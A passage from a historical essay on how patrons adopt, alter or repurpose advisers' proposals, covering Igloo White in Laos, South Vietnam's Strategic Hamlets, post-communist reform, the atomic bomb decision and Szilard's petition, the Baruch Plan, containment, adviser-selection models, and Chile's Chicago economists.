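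The truck barrier in Laos, which became known as Igloo White, followed the scientists' design much more closely. Aircraft dropped sensors along the Trail, and a computer centre in Thailand used their signals to predict where a convoy would be. Strike aircraft could usually attack within five minutes. Brush reports that research and development cost $1.6 billion and the centre cost $600 million, in addition to operating costs.

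Brush also reports that fighter-bomber missions in Laos rose from about 25 a day in 1965 to more than 200 a day in 1969. The sensors can't explain all of this increase, because much of it came before them. A U.S. Air Force history dates the start of the American campaign against infiltration routes in Laos to December 1964. Deitchman and colleagues counted about 500 missions a month over southern Laos in 1965 and 5,000 a month in 1966, or roughly 165 a day. Brush and Deitchman and colleagues may define missions differently, but heavy bombing seems to have been under way when the scientists met.

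The sensors went on to support more bombing than the advisers had planned. The advisers had estimated that 500 well-directed strike missions a month would be enough for both zones, a tenth of what the United States was already flying over southern Laos. They also expected the number to fall if the barrier worked, because fewer trucks and soldiers would try to cross. By 1969 the total was above 6,000 a month. Sensors did not direct all of these missions, but they had clearly not led the Air Force to fly fewer.

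On 31 March 1968, after the Tet Offensive, Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam. With Igloo White operating in Laos, the United States now had something close to the combination the scientists had wanted. But the Air Force sent many of the aircraft freed by the halt to bomb Laos and South Vietnam.

The results are hard to measure. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed 12,000 trucks in 1971, and officials estimated that only a fifth of the supplies entering the Trail that year reached their destination. Those estimates came from people with an interest in the programme. Brush also cites figures of 630,000 soldiers and 400,000 weapons moving down the Trail between 1966 and 1971. By 1972 the Trail had paved roads and a fuel pipeline. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, thought the bombing had only forced Hanoi to send more men. He said Hanoi had once sent three men south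 to get two in place, and now sent five.

### Thompson's slow hamlets and Nhu's fast ones

South Vietnam's Strategic Hamlet programme is a better example of a patron dropping an explicit condition. Robert Thompson, a British official who had helped defeat a communist insurgency in Malaya, arrived in Saigon in 1961 to lead a British advisory mission. He proposed that President Ngo Dinh Diem's government fortify villages so that guerrillas could not get food, recruits or information from them. It would start in relatively safe parts of the Mekong Delta. Soldiers would clear each area, and police and local militia would hold it before the programme moved to the next.

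The slow pace was essential to the plan. A fence and a few armed villagers could keep out a small band of guerrillas, but they needed help nearby to resist a large unit. If each new hamlet stood next to secure ones, the defended area would have a short edge and a safe interior. Hamlets scattered across hostile country would have to defend themselves alone.

Diem accepted the hamlets but not the proposed pace. His brother and political adviser, Ngo Dinh Nhu, took charge of the programme and extended it across the country. The first large operation began in March 1962 in Binh Duong, a province where the guerrillas were already strong. The Defense Department's history of the programme records that only 70 of the first 205 or so families moved willingly, and that soldiers forced out the rest.

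Officials came to treat the number of hamlets as the goal. By the end of September 1962 the South Vietnamese government claimed 3,225 completed hamlets containing 4.3 million people, about a third of the population. Thompson complained in *Defeating Communist Insurgency* (1966) that South Vietnam had created more than 8,000 hamlets in under two years, whereas the British had needed more than three years to set up 500 defended villages in Malaya.

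Far fewer hamlets were secure than the government claimed. In Long An province, just south of Saigon, officials listed 219 completed hamlets at the end of September 1963. Two months later, American advisers and a new province chief put the number at about 45. Long An was one of the worst provinces, so its figures do not represent the whole country. Part of the drop may also reflect the disorder after army officers overthrew and killed Diem and Nhu on 1 and 2 November. Mark Moyar, in *Triumph Forsaken* (2006), argues that the programme had been working until the coup wrecked it. But McNamara, after visiting in December 1963, told Johnson that conditions in the countryside had probably been getting worse since July and that false reporting had hidden this from Washington.

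Other historians question whether Diem was following Thompson's plan. Philip Catton, in *Diem's Final Failure* (2002), and Edward Miller, in *Misalliance* (2013), argue that Diem and his brother Nhu had their own coherent programme. The brothers had tried to regroup peasants in larger settlements from 1959, before Thompson arrived, and they drew on experiments by their own provincial officials. Nhu wanted the hamlets to produce a new class of local leaders and to defend and support themselves, so that South Vietnam would depend less on American money and soldiers. He believed that covering the country quickly would deprive the guerrillas of a refuge and give the peasants a cause to join. From his point of view, Thompson's plan would have left most of the population unprotected for years.

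If this is right, Diem and Nhu repurposed the hamlets as much as they mismanaged them. They may also have found British and American backing useful for a project they already planned. But even with a coherent purpose, the pace was unworkable. Nhu's hamlets needed willing villagers, but forced moves and unpaid labour on the fences turned many against the government. Provincial officials had to meet quotas and could report success as soon as a fence was up.

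### Those who profit from a half-finished reform

An adviser may accept partial adoption, hoping the patron will add the missing conditions later. Joel Hellman gave a reason to doubt that patrons will do so in *Winners Take All* (1998), a study of post-communist countries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Economists had advised these countries' governments to free prices, sell state companies, open markets to competition and build courts that could enforce the law. Many governments made some of these reforms and then stopped.

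Hellman found that the most damaging opposition came from people who had done well out of the early reforms. Managers stripped the assets of state firms they had gained control of. Bankers profited from unstable money and opposed efforts to stabilise it. Local officials kept competitors out of their regions and took a share of the monopoly profits. Political scientists had expected the resistance to come from people who lost out at first, such as workers whose factories closed, and many therefore thought reforming governments needed protection from voters.

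Suppose a government frees foreign trade but still holds the domestic price of oil at 10 when the world price is 100. Anyone with access to the cheap oil and an export licence can make 90 on each unit. They could not export the oil before the reform, and they would lose the profit if the government also freed the domestic price and it rose towards 100. They therefore support freeing trade but oppose freeing the price. Their profits also give them the money to oppose it effectively, while the cost falls on millions of people who each lose a little.

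Hellman compared the progress of reform in more than twenty post-communist countries with their politics. The countries that went furthest generally had competitive elections, frequent changes of government and broad coalitions. Governments that were more secure in office tended to stall partway. The countries that went furthest also had smaller falls in output on the whole and recovered sooner, while inequality rose most sharply in those that stopped partway. This fits his argument that voters hurt by reform could help to complete it by keeping its early winners from controlling the state.

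The comparison cannot establish causation, because the most successful reformers, such as Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, were also close to Western Europe and could hope to join the European Union. That gave them a separate reason both to hold fair elections and to finish their reforms.

Later research supports part of his argument. Scott Gehlbach and Edmund Malesky, in *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010), found that reform could advance further where more political actors could block decisions, because a single interest group had more difficulty capturing all of them. Timothy Frye instead blamed political polarization in *Building States and Markets after Communism* (2010). He found that reform was slower and less consistent where former communists and their opponents were bitterly divided. Businesses had little reason to invest under rules that the next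 government might reverse. On his account, frequent changes of government help only if the main parties broadly agree on the economy's direction.

China fits Hellman's argument less well. From the 1980s its government let firms sell extra output at market prices while still delivering fixed quotas at planned prices. The gap between the two prices created the kind of profits he described, and officials exploited it. Yet the planned share shrank, and most prices eventually became market prices. Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Gérard Roland, in *Reform without Losers* (2000), explain that the quotas protected people who depended on the old system while the market grew. A partial reform can therefore lead to a fuller one, particularly when the protected part is fixed in size and the rest of the economy can outgrow it.

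If a patron adopts the profitable part of an adviser's proposal first, doing so may create a group with both the power and the motive to block the rest. The adviser has a better chance of getting the whole proposal adopted if the conditions take effect at the same time as the means, or if the patron cannot collect the profit until the conditions are in place.

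## When the purpose changes after the proposal is adopted

In 1939 Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein urged the American government to act on atomic weapons because they feared that Germany would build them. By the end of 1944 American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The American project continued, and in August 1945 American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on two cities in Japan, although Szilard and Einstein had never feared that Japan would build a bomb.

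### The letter of 1939

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, left Germany soon after Hitler came to power in 1933. Later that year he realised that an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) explains that he assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty because he knew no other way to keep it from the public.

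After German chemists split the uranium atom in 1938, Szilard helped draft a letter to President Roosevelt for Einstein to sign. The two men warned that a single bomb might destroy a whole port, and they pointed to signs of German interest, such as a halt on uranium sales from occupied Czechoslovakia. They wanted Roosevelt to appoint a trusted go-between with the physicists, find money for experiments and secure a supply of uranium. Germany was their reason for hurrying, but they set no conditions on the use of a bomb and did not ask Roosevelt to stop if the German danger passed.

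Roosevelt set up a committee, which granted $6,000. In February 1940 Szilard tried to force the government to do more. He sent a journal a paper on how to make a chain reaction with uranium and graphite, and Einstein told the White House that it would be published unless somebody delayed it. This helped win another meeting, although the committee's chairman at first wanted to leave Szilard out because the subject was secret. Szilard himself was pressing for secrecy, and that spring he urged Enrico Fermi, who was running the experiments, not to publish a key measurement. Fermi thought this absurd and lost his temper, but gave in when the head of their department agreed with Szilard.

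Szilard and Einstein had made the American government curious, but it made its large commitment later, on the promise of a weapon that could win the war. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits that commitment to a British report of 1941 and the physicists who championed it in Washington. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, the British wrote that a bomb could be ready by the end of 1943 and would be decisive in the war. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the report to Roosevelt. The president approved a huge expansion and reserved decisions about use for himself and five advisers, none a nuclear physicist. By Ord's figures, the United States spent $15 million in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

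### Bohr's request and Rotblat's departure

The physicist Niels Bohr joined the project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. He wanted Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it was ready, as a first step towards controlling such weapons jointly. Churchill saw him in May 1944. By the usual account, the prime minister spent much of the meeting arguing with his own science adviser, and told Bohr he would be honoured to receive a letter as long as it was not about politics. A few days later Bohr wrote to him about the project's progress, and still warned about the rivalry between nations that might follow (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944).

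Roosevelt was friendlier when he met Bohr in August. In September, however, he and Churchill agreed at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park to keep the project secret. They also agreed that they might, after careful thought, use the bomb against Japan, and that officials should make sure Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. Churchill had some reason for caution, since a Soviet physicist had recently invited Bohr to Moscow. But Soviet spies had already reported on the project, so the secrecy kept little from Stalin, and the allies lost a chance to build trust.

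At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, Bohr shared his worries with Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's director, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had believed he was helping to prevent a Nazi victory. When he learned late that year that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos forbade him to tell his colleagues why.

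His departure may have had other causes. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the view of Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish nationality, and Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to go home. Removing everyone who was not British from the team simplified the quarrel. Groves's remark rests on Rotblat's memory, and Rotblat first published it four decades later. Wellerstein thinks it plausible but almost too neat. Rotblat stayed for about eight months after hearing it, which suggests that the news about Germany mattered more.

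The news reached others slowly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994) describes how the British concluded in 1943 that there would be no German bomb and told Groves, who did not believe them. Captured papers confirmed it late in 1944, but Groves tried to limit who heard about it. Rotblat gives other reasons why scientists stayed even when they knew. Many wanted to see whether the weapon would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, others feared for their careers, and most were content to let somebody else decide how to use it. Einstein, who had no part in the project, later said that he would never have lifted a finger if he had known the Germans would fail.

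### Szilard's meeting with Byrnes

By spring 1945 Szilard, working at the project's laboratory in Chicago, was asking what the bomb was now for. He wrote Roosevelt a memorandum in which he warned of an arms race with Russia and suggested delaying use of the bomb, setting up international controls and creating a cabinet-level committee through which scientists could advise the government. Einstein supplied a letter of introduction, although secrecy prevented Szilard from telling him why he was worried. Eleanor Roosevelt agreed to see Szilard on 8 May, but the president died on 12 April.

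Szilard knew nobody close to the new president, Harry Truman, so he found a colleague from Truman's home city who could get him an appointment at the White House. Truman's secretary sent him to James Byrnes, a former senator who was about to become secretary of state. Szilard met Byrnes at Byrnes's home in South Carolina on 28 May.

As Szilard tells it, Byrnes rejected each of his points. Szilard feared that using the bomb would hurry Russia into building its own, but Byrnes replied that Russia had no uranium, according to Groves. Szilard said that low-grade ore would do and that nobody could rule it out in so large a country. When Szilard suggested not even testing the bomb until the government had a policy, Byrnes asked how Congress would ever vote more money for research if it saw no results from the first two billion dollars. Byrnes also hoped that a show of power would make Russia easier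 to deal with in Eastern Europe, and reminded Szilard that he came from Hungary. Szilard thought this argument absurd, given the risk of a war that would destroy both countries.

In his own account, which Palladium quotes, Byrnes said he did not think scientists should discuss the matter with the cabinet, and that Szilard's manner and desire to take part in policymaking made a bad impression on him. He had some grounds for the first objection, since nobody had elected Szilard or made him responsible for ending the war. But he had no good answer on uranium, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Szilard later conceded to Byrnes the point that keeping the bomb secret would have achieved nothing, because the government would not have made a policy without public pressure.

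### The case for using the bomb

Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago project, now asked a committee under the physicist James Franck to consider whether and how to use the bomb. Its *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems*, known as the Franck Report, went to the War Department in June 1945. Franck and his colleagues argued that the United States could not prevent an arms race by keeping the science secret or buying up the raw materials, and that a larger arsenal would not protect the country from sudden attack. They recommended showing the bomb to other nations in an uninhabited place before deciding whether to use it on Japan.

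Compton forwarded the report with a covering letter that weakened it. He pointed out that the committee had not considered the lives a quick end to the war might save, or whether anyone would accept international control without seeing what the bomb could do. Szilard never learned whether Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, read the report.

It also came late, because Stimson's Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb's use and included Byrnes, had already recommended dropping it without warning on a Japanese war plant surrounded by workers' homes. The committee's scientific panel consisted of Compton, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. In mid-June they considered a demonstration but could not think of one likely to end the war. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) quotes their conclusion that they saw "no acceptable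 alternative to direct military use". They also advised telling Russia and other allies about the bomb beforehand, but at the Potsdam conference in July Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

Oppenheimer had his own reason for favouring the bomb's use. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he believed that people would not understand the bomb, or support sensible policies towards it, until they had seen it used. Szilard had made a similar argument in a January 1944 letter to Bush. He wrote that no peace could last if two powers had such weapons without being in a permanent political union, so somebody would have to control all the world's uranium deposits, by force if necessary. He doubted that governments would act on this unless powerful atomic bombs had been used in the war and the public had grasped what they could do.

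Szilard's later opposition was therefore a change of mind. Even his complaints about secrecy were at first about speed. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, notes from the following month, Szilard (1944) blamed the secrecy rules for delaying the bomb, because groups working on related problems could not compare results. He also objected that officials gave authority to men with only second-hand knowledge. The scientists, he complained, had no way to put a joint recommendation on record, which he needed to do a year later to argue against using the bomb.

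### The petition

In July 1945 Szilard circulated a petition among the project's scientists. In the first version, he called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and asked Truman not to use them in that phase of the war. He argued in his covering letter that the scientists had a special duty to state an opinion because they were the only members of the public who knew enough to hold one. Fifty-nine people signed. Szilard noticed that the leading physicists in Chicago had signed but the chemists had not. The chemists told him that the only question was whether the bomb would save more lives than it took.

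The second version, of 17 July, gained 70 signatures because it was milder. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, the signers asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed peace terms and Japan had refused them. If Japan did refuse, they wanted him to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding.

Edward Teller did not circulate the petition at Los Alamos. He later said that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it and that he was ashamed of giving in. But his letter to Szilard of 2 July 1945 is better evidence of what he thought at the time. In it, he wrote that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal.

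Franck and others would sign Szilard's petition only if it went through official channels, so Szilard reluctantly gave it to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Nichols sent it to Groves on 25 July, the day the War Department issued the order to drop the bomb. Groves kept it for a week before sending it to Stimson's office, where an assistant filed it. Truman never saw it. The following year, a lieutenant explained that the proper authorities had already settled the question and that the president had been abroad. When Szilard wanted to publish the petition after the war, Groves had it classified secret. An officer supposed that Groves did not want readers to learn of dissent inside the project.

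The petition probably would not have changed Truman's mind, because he could have claimed to have met much of what its second version asked for. On 26 July the United States, Britain and China published terms of surrender, which Japan's prime minister publicly dismissed two days later. The terms were less detailed than Szilard wanted, and they did not mention the bomb or the emperor's future, an issue that mattered greatly to the Japanese government.

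The scientists were also divided. In a poll of 150 at the Chicago laboratory, 46% wanted a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, 37% preferred a demonstration without an attack, and 15% wanted whatever use would be most effective. The pollsters did not define "military demonstration", so some who chose it may have been endorsing something close to the bombing of Hiroshima.

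### Did the government's aim ever change?

One explanation for these failures is that the project no longer depended on its original reason or on the people who had supplied that reason. By the time the German threat disappeared, the project had factories, a large workforce and a commander whose task was to deliver a weapon. Officials also had to justify what they had spent. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, said that Congress would not investigate the project if it succeeded and would investigate nothing else if it failed. In March 1945 Byrnes warned Roosevelt of relentless criticism if the project failed.

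Secrecy made it even harder to reconsider. The scientists could not easily discuss the bomb's purpose, compare what they knew about Germany or take their case to the public. In Arrow's model, a seller loses his leverage when he explains his idea. The physicists kept theirs for longer because the government needed their labour to turn the idea into a bomb. But they could use this leverage only by leaving together, and Rotblat, the one man who seems to have left because Germany was not building a bomb, could not tell the others why. By mid-1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its share of the work, so Groves could safely ignore it.

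The rival explanation is that the government had always intended to use the bomb if it could build one in time. *“Always” the target?* (1995), by Arjun Makhijani, the head of a research institute on energy and the environment, contains much of the evidence. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that successful use might determine the outcome of the war, and warned him what would happen if the enemy got the bomb first. On 5 May 1943 the committee that oversaw the project discussed targets and generally favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk in the Pacific. It reasoned that a bomb that failed to explode there would sink in deep water, and that the Japanese were less likely than the Germans to learn from it. Later that year the project chose the B-29, an aircraft the air force never meant to use in Europe. In April 1945 Groves wrote to Stimson that the target "is and was always expected to be Japan".

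Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, told Makhijani that this amazed him, because he and his colleagues had believed until Germany surrendered that it was the first target. Makhijani calls the evidence fragmentary, and the committee was speculating about a weapon that was years away. Groves also wrote in his memoirs that Roosevelt told him in late 1944 to be ready to bomb Germany if the war there lasted long enough. But these officials wanted a weapon to use, whichever country they had in mind. Stimson wrote in 1947 that he had never heard the president or any other responsible official suggest that it should not be used.

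This explanation fits the bombing of Japan better. Momentum cannot account for the discussion of Truk, which took place when Los Alamos had been open for only a few weeks and the government had yet to spend most of the money. Officials had always had two reasons for the project, and the scientists who feared Germany shared only one of them. When that reason disappeared, the other was enough to keep the project going. Momentum and secrecy are more useful for explaining why nobody in authority reopened the question in December 1944 and why the objections arrived so late.

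The wish to impress Russia may have been a later addition. The historian Gar Alperovitz has argued that it was a main reason for using the bomb. Barton Bernstein considers it a bonus for leaders who would have used the bomb against Japan anyway. Byrnes's remarks to Szilard show that he had it in mind, but not how much it influenced Truman.

### From Acheson and Lilienthal to Baruch

After the war the government took up the idea of international control, which Bohr and Szilard had both urged. In January 1946 Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to prepare a plan. Acheson appointed a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

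The Acheson-Lilienthal report, published in March, argued that inspectors alone could not police a ban on weapons, because the same mines and plants serve reactors and bombs, and inspectors would have to judge a nation's intentions. The consultants therefore proposed that an international authority should run every dangerous activity and license nations to carry out the safe ones. Any nation found running its own uranium mine or enrichment plant would then be in violation, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a country that seized the plants on its territory would alarm the others before it could make many bombs.

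Truman and Byrnes chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him feel sick. Baruch refused to be a messenger for other people's proposals and got Truman's approval for several changes before he spoke on 14 June.

| Subject | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | An international authority owns and runs them | Much the same |
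| Uranium and thorium | The authority owns the mines or controls them through leases | The authority has "dominion" over supplies, which need not mean ownership |
| Violations | No fixed penalties; other nations get a warning and decide what to do | The treaty sets penalties, which must be swift and certain |
| Veto in the Security Council | Not addressed | No country can use its veto to protect a violator |
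| American bombs | Production stops at some stage, to be settled later | Production stops only once controls and penalties are in force |

Here the patron kept most of the proposed means but added conditions, including penalties for violations. Baruch thought that a treaty without penalties would be worthless, and that the peace treaties of the 1920s had proved this. He also had to consider the Senate, which would have to ratify the treaty. Acheson objected that punishing a great power would mean war, whatever the treaty's terms. He thought the penalty clause therefore added no protection and gave the Soviet Union a reason to refuse.

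The Soviet Union did refuse. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks. Only the United States had any. He also defended the veto. On 30 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report had no effect without Soviet agreement.

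The United States and the Soviet Union probably would not have reached an agreement even without Baruch's additions. Stalin had ordered his scientists to build a bomb as quickly as possible after Hiroshima. Even the original plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreign managers while the Americans kept their bombs for an unstated period. The American government was hedging too. It tested two more bombs at Bikini in July 1946, and Congress restricted the sharing of atomic information in that year's Atomic Energy Act.

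### Kennan's containment and Nitze's

George Kennan, a diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, proposed a strategy to his government in a telegram of February 1946. He explained that Soviet leaders needed a hostile outside world to justify their dictatorship, so friendly gestures would not change their behaviour. But they had no fixed timetable and usually withdrew when they met strong resistance. The West was much stronger and could be patient. Kennan mostly recommended informing the public, keeping American society healthy and offering Europe a better future.

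The telegram established George Kennan's reputation. In 1947 he became the first head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, and that July he published "The Sources of Soviet Conduct" under the pseudonym "X". He called for "long-term, patient but firm and vigilant containment" of Russian expansion, and expected that the Soviet system would eventually break up or mellow. The journalist Walter Lippmann quickly attacked the idea as a military strategy that would let Moscow choose where to fight and oblige the United States to support weak governments around the Soviet border.

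Lippmann had some excuse for reading it this way. Kennan wrote of meeting the Russians with "unalterable counter-force at every point" where they threatened a peaceful world, and he did not say what kind of force. In his 1967 memoirs, he called this omission a serious failure. He wrote that he had meant political resistance to a political threat, and that he had wanted to defend only the few regions with enough industry to fight a modern war. Earlier evidence supports this account. In an unsent letter to Lippmann, drafted in April 1948, he denied that Russia wanted to invade anyone. His staff had also helped to design the Marshall Plan, which fought communism in Western Europe with economic aid.

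Paul Nitze succeeded Kennan at the Policy Planning Staff in January 1950. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the previous August, and communists had won the civil war in China. Truman asked for a review of American strategy, and Nitze led the group that produced NSC-68 that April. NSC-68 kept the word "containment" and reaffirmed objectives that Kennan's staff had helped to write in 1948. But it argued that containment without superior military strength was "no more than a policy of bluff", and that a defeat of free institutions anywhere was a defeat everywhere. It projected that the Soviet Union would have about 200 atomic bombs by 1954 and called for a rapid build-up of conventional and nuclear forces.

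Kennan disagreed with the analysis. He thought Soviet leaders had no plan to attack the West and that Nitze's group was judging them by what they could do instead of what they wanted. In January 1950 he had sent Acheson, by then secretary of state, a long paper urging him to try again for international control of nuclear weapons before building a hydrogen bomb, and not to base American defence on using them first. It had little effect. Acheson later admitted that the purpose of NSC-68 was to bludgeon the minds of senior officials into a decision, which made it hard to include distinctions like Kennan's between Soviet abilities and intentions.

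Historians disagree about how far Nitze departed from Kennan. John Lewis Gaddis, in *Strategies of Containment* (1982), sees a real break. Kennan wanted to defend selected strongpoints with whatever means suited the United States, whereas Nitze's group wanted to defend the whole perimeter and assumed that the country could afford it. C. Ben Wright studied Kennan's papers for "Mr. 'X' and Containment" (1976) and concluded that military force had been a larger part of his original idea than he later claimed. Kennan published an angry reply. Melvyn Leffler, in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992), argues that NSC-68 did little to change the government's goals and that its novelty was the amount of spending it proposed to achieve them.

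In Leffler's account, officials kept Kennan's aim but dropped his limits on the means, so this was partial adoption more than repurposing. Kennan made this easier by leaving the limits out of his best-known text. When he stated them later, they looked like second thoughts, and officials could already call their policy "containment" without his support.

The staff that Kennan had built outlasted his ideas and wrote NSC-68, but past spending does little to explain the change, because Congress had not yet voted the money. Truman had been holding the defence budget to about $13 billion, and he put the paper aside until somebody could tell him what it would cost. Then North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and many in Washington took this as proof that Nitze was right about Soviet intentions. Kennan supported sending American troops but opposed advancing into the North. Truman approved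 NSC-68 in September, and Congress voted about $48 billion for defence that year.

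## Choosing advisers, and using their authority to justify decisions

A patron who dislikes an adviser's conditions can consult somebody else instead of arguing with him. By 1950 Acheson was taking advice on the Soviet Union from Nitze instead of Kennan, and NSC-68 reflected the change. A patron can also choose an adviser whose reputation will help persuade other people.

### Why a patron may want a biased adviser

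A patron who picks like-minded advisers may be acting rationally, not out of vanity or foolishness. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modelled a rational decision-maker who uses imperfect advice, and found that under certain reasonable circumstances the decision-maker should prefer sources that share his leaning. This holds even if biased advice is no easier to get than other advice and the decision-maker takes no pleasure in it.

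Advice is useful only if it might change a decision. Suppose a ruler thinks a canal has a 70% chance of success. He gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, so without advice he builds it and expects to gain 0.4. Three engineers have equally good evidence about the site but differ in how much evidence they need before they advise against building.

| Engineer | Objects to a canal that would succeed | Objects to a canal that would fail | Chance of success after an objection |
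|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | 5% | 40% | 23% |
| Neutral | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Sceptic | 60% | 95% | 60% |

Only the enthusiast's objection can give the ruler a reason to stop. The sceptic objects so often that the ruler still expects the canal to succeed after an objection from him, and the neutral engineer's objection leaves the odds even. Consulting the enthusiast raises the ruler's expected gain to 0.485, while consulting either of the others adds nothing. The enthusiast will approve most of the bad canals, but the ruler would have built those without advice.

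Myers (1998) applied the argument to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*. A president learns more about the dangers of a war from a hawk's unexpected warning than from the same warning by a neutral official, and this matters most to leaders who will have to answer for mistakes.

The argument depends on the patron's starting belief. If the ruler is 70% confident only because he has always listened to enthusiasts, another enthusiast will not correct him often enough. The argument also covers only the patron's interests. People who live beside the canal might prefer him to listen to the sceptic.

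A patron who needs other people's consent has a reason to choose an adviser whose aims differ from her own. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, built on Calvert's work by adding a parliament that must approve the minister's project. Only the adviser knows one part of the project's value, and that part is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Suppose the minister adds 0.2 to it because she likes the project, and the decisive member of parliament subtracts 0.5 because he dislikes it.

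An adviser who shares the minister's leaning recommends the project whenever the unknown part is above −0.2. Parliament knows this, so it infers from his approval that the unknown part averages 0.4, which is too low to overcome its reluctance. A neutral adviser recommends the project only when the unknown part is above 0, so his approval implies an average of 0.5, which is just enough. The minister therefore does better with the neutral adviser, even though he rejects some projects she would like. Her expected gain is 0.35, compared with 0.36 if she could use the adviser who shares her leaning and ignore parliament. In the full model she is unsure how reluctant parliament is, but she faces the same trade-off.

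A patron may appoint an adviser because of the adviser's reputation for independence, so the appointment does not show that the patron shares the adviser's aims.

Leaders also have to weigh loyalty against knowledge. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, modelled a leader who can consult a well-informed expert, a less informed but loyal adviser whose views are closer to hers, or both. She should hear both when their biases are small. As the expert's bias grows, she should at first drop the loyal adviser, because any one report moves her decision less when she has other information, so the expert can exaggerate with less risk of pushing her too far. Adding a second adviser as well informed as the expert would lower the largest bias at which the expert stays honest from 1/8 to 1/10, on a scale where decisions run from 0 to 1. Once the expert is too biased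 to be honest even when consulted alone, she should replace him with the loyal adviser.

Migrow and colleagues use this result to explain why a new leader with very different politics may dismiss even highly competent officials. The leader they describe faces no threat to her power. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin argued in a 2011 paper that dictators, who do face such threats, may avoid able advisers because they would also be more dangerous as traitors.

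The advice that reaches a patron is therefore a biased sample of the advice available. If nine of a president's ten economists support a policy, the agreement may only reflect whom he hired. An adviser whose ideas a patron adopts will naturally think he persuaded the patron, but the patron may already have wanted ideas of that kind and chosen him for them.

### The Chicago economists in Chile

Chile is a good case for distinguishing the selection of advisers from persuasion by them, because a group of economists there wrote their programme before they had a patron to adopt it. Most had studied at the Catholic University in Santiago and then at the University of Chicago, through an exchange that the US government supported. According to ProMarket, a publication based at the University of Chicago, they worked in a think tank financed by Agustín Edwards, who owned the newspaper *El Mercurio*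 and one of the country's largest business groups. After the Marxist Salvador Allende won the 1970 presidential election, they prepared a plan for a future government.

The plan became known as *El Ladrillo* ("The Brick") and called for lower tariffs, a value-added tax, and widespread privatization, including of social security. Arnold Harberger, who had taught many of its authors, later said that even the traditional Chilean right had thought it "too market-oriented, too open-economy, and too technocratic", as Bunk's *Neoliberal Economists Like Milton Friedman Cheered On Augusto Pinochet’s Dictatorship* reports. Its authors finished it a few weeks before the armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973.

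Accounts differ on how closely the economists worked with the plotters. Inkstick's *Chile's Chicago Boys* describes a sailing club that Edwards co-founded in 1967, whose members knew about the economic plan and included business administrators he employed and naval officers who later helped plan the coup. Sergio de Castro, the leading figure among the economists, wrote the prologue to Centro de Estudios Públicos' *El Ladrillo*, the 1992 edition that made the text public. He recalled that only one of the authors had contact with the navy's leaders, and that the others were surprised to learn that the junta had their document. The two accounts are compatible, since one contact would have been enough to deliver it, but de Castro had an obvious reason to play down the connection.

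Whether the CIA funded the economists' work is also disputed. In *The 'Chicago Boys' in Chile* (The Nation, 1976), Orlando Letelier, a former minister and ambassador to Washington under Allende, cited a US Senate committee's disclosure that "CIA collaborators" had helped plan the junta's first economic measures. Witnesses said that some of the economists had received CIA funds for research that included a 300-page plan.

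Bunk reports that *El Ladrillo* was on the desk of every major figure in the new government the morning after the coup. Two days later the junta made de Castro a senior adviser at the economics ministry. It freed many prices and devalued the currency, but it cut tariffs and public spending gradually and did not adopt the whole programme for another year and a half. Many officers thought that large state companies were essential to national security, and General Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander, wanted the state to keep a larger social role. Raúl Sáez, an engineer who became minister for economic coordination, favoured slower change.

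The Chicago economists had an advantage over these rivals because they could offer a complete plan and people to carry it out. Apart from the navy, the armed forces had neither an economic programme nor economists of their own. Gradual measures were also failing to control inflation, which had peaked at almost 700% in 1973 and was still 369% at the end of 1974.

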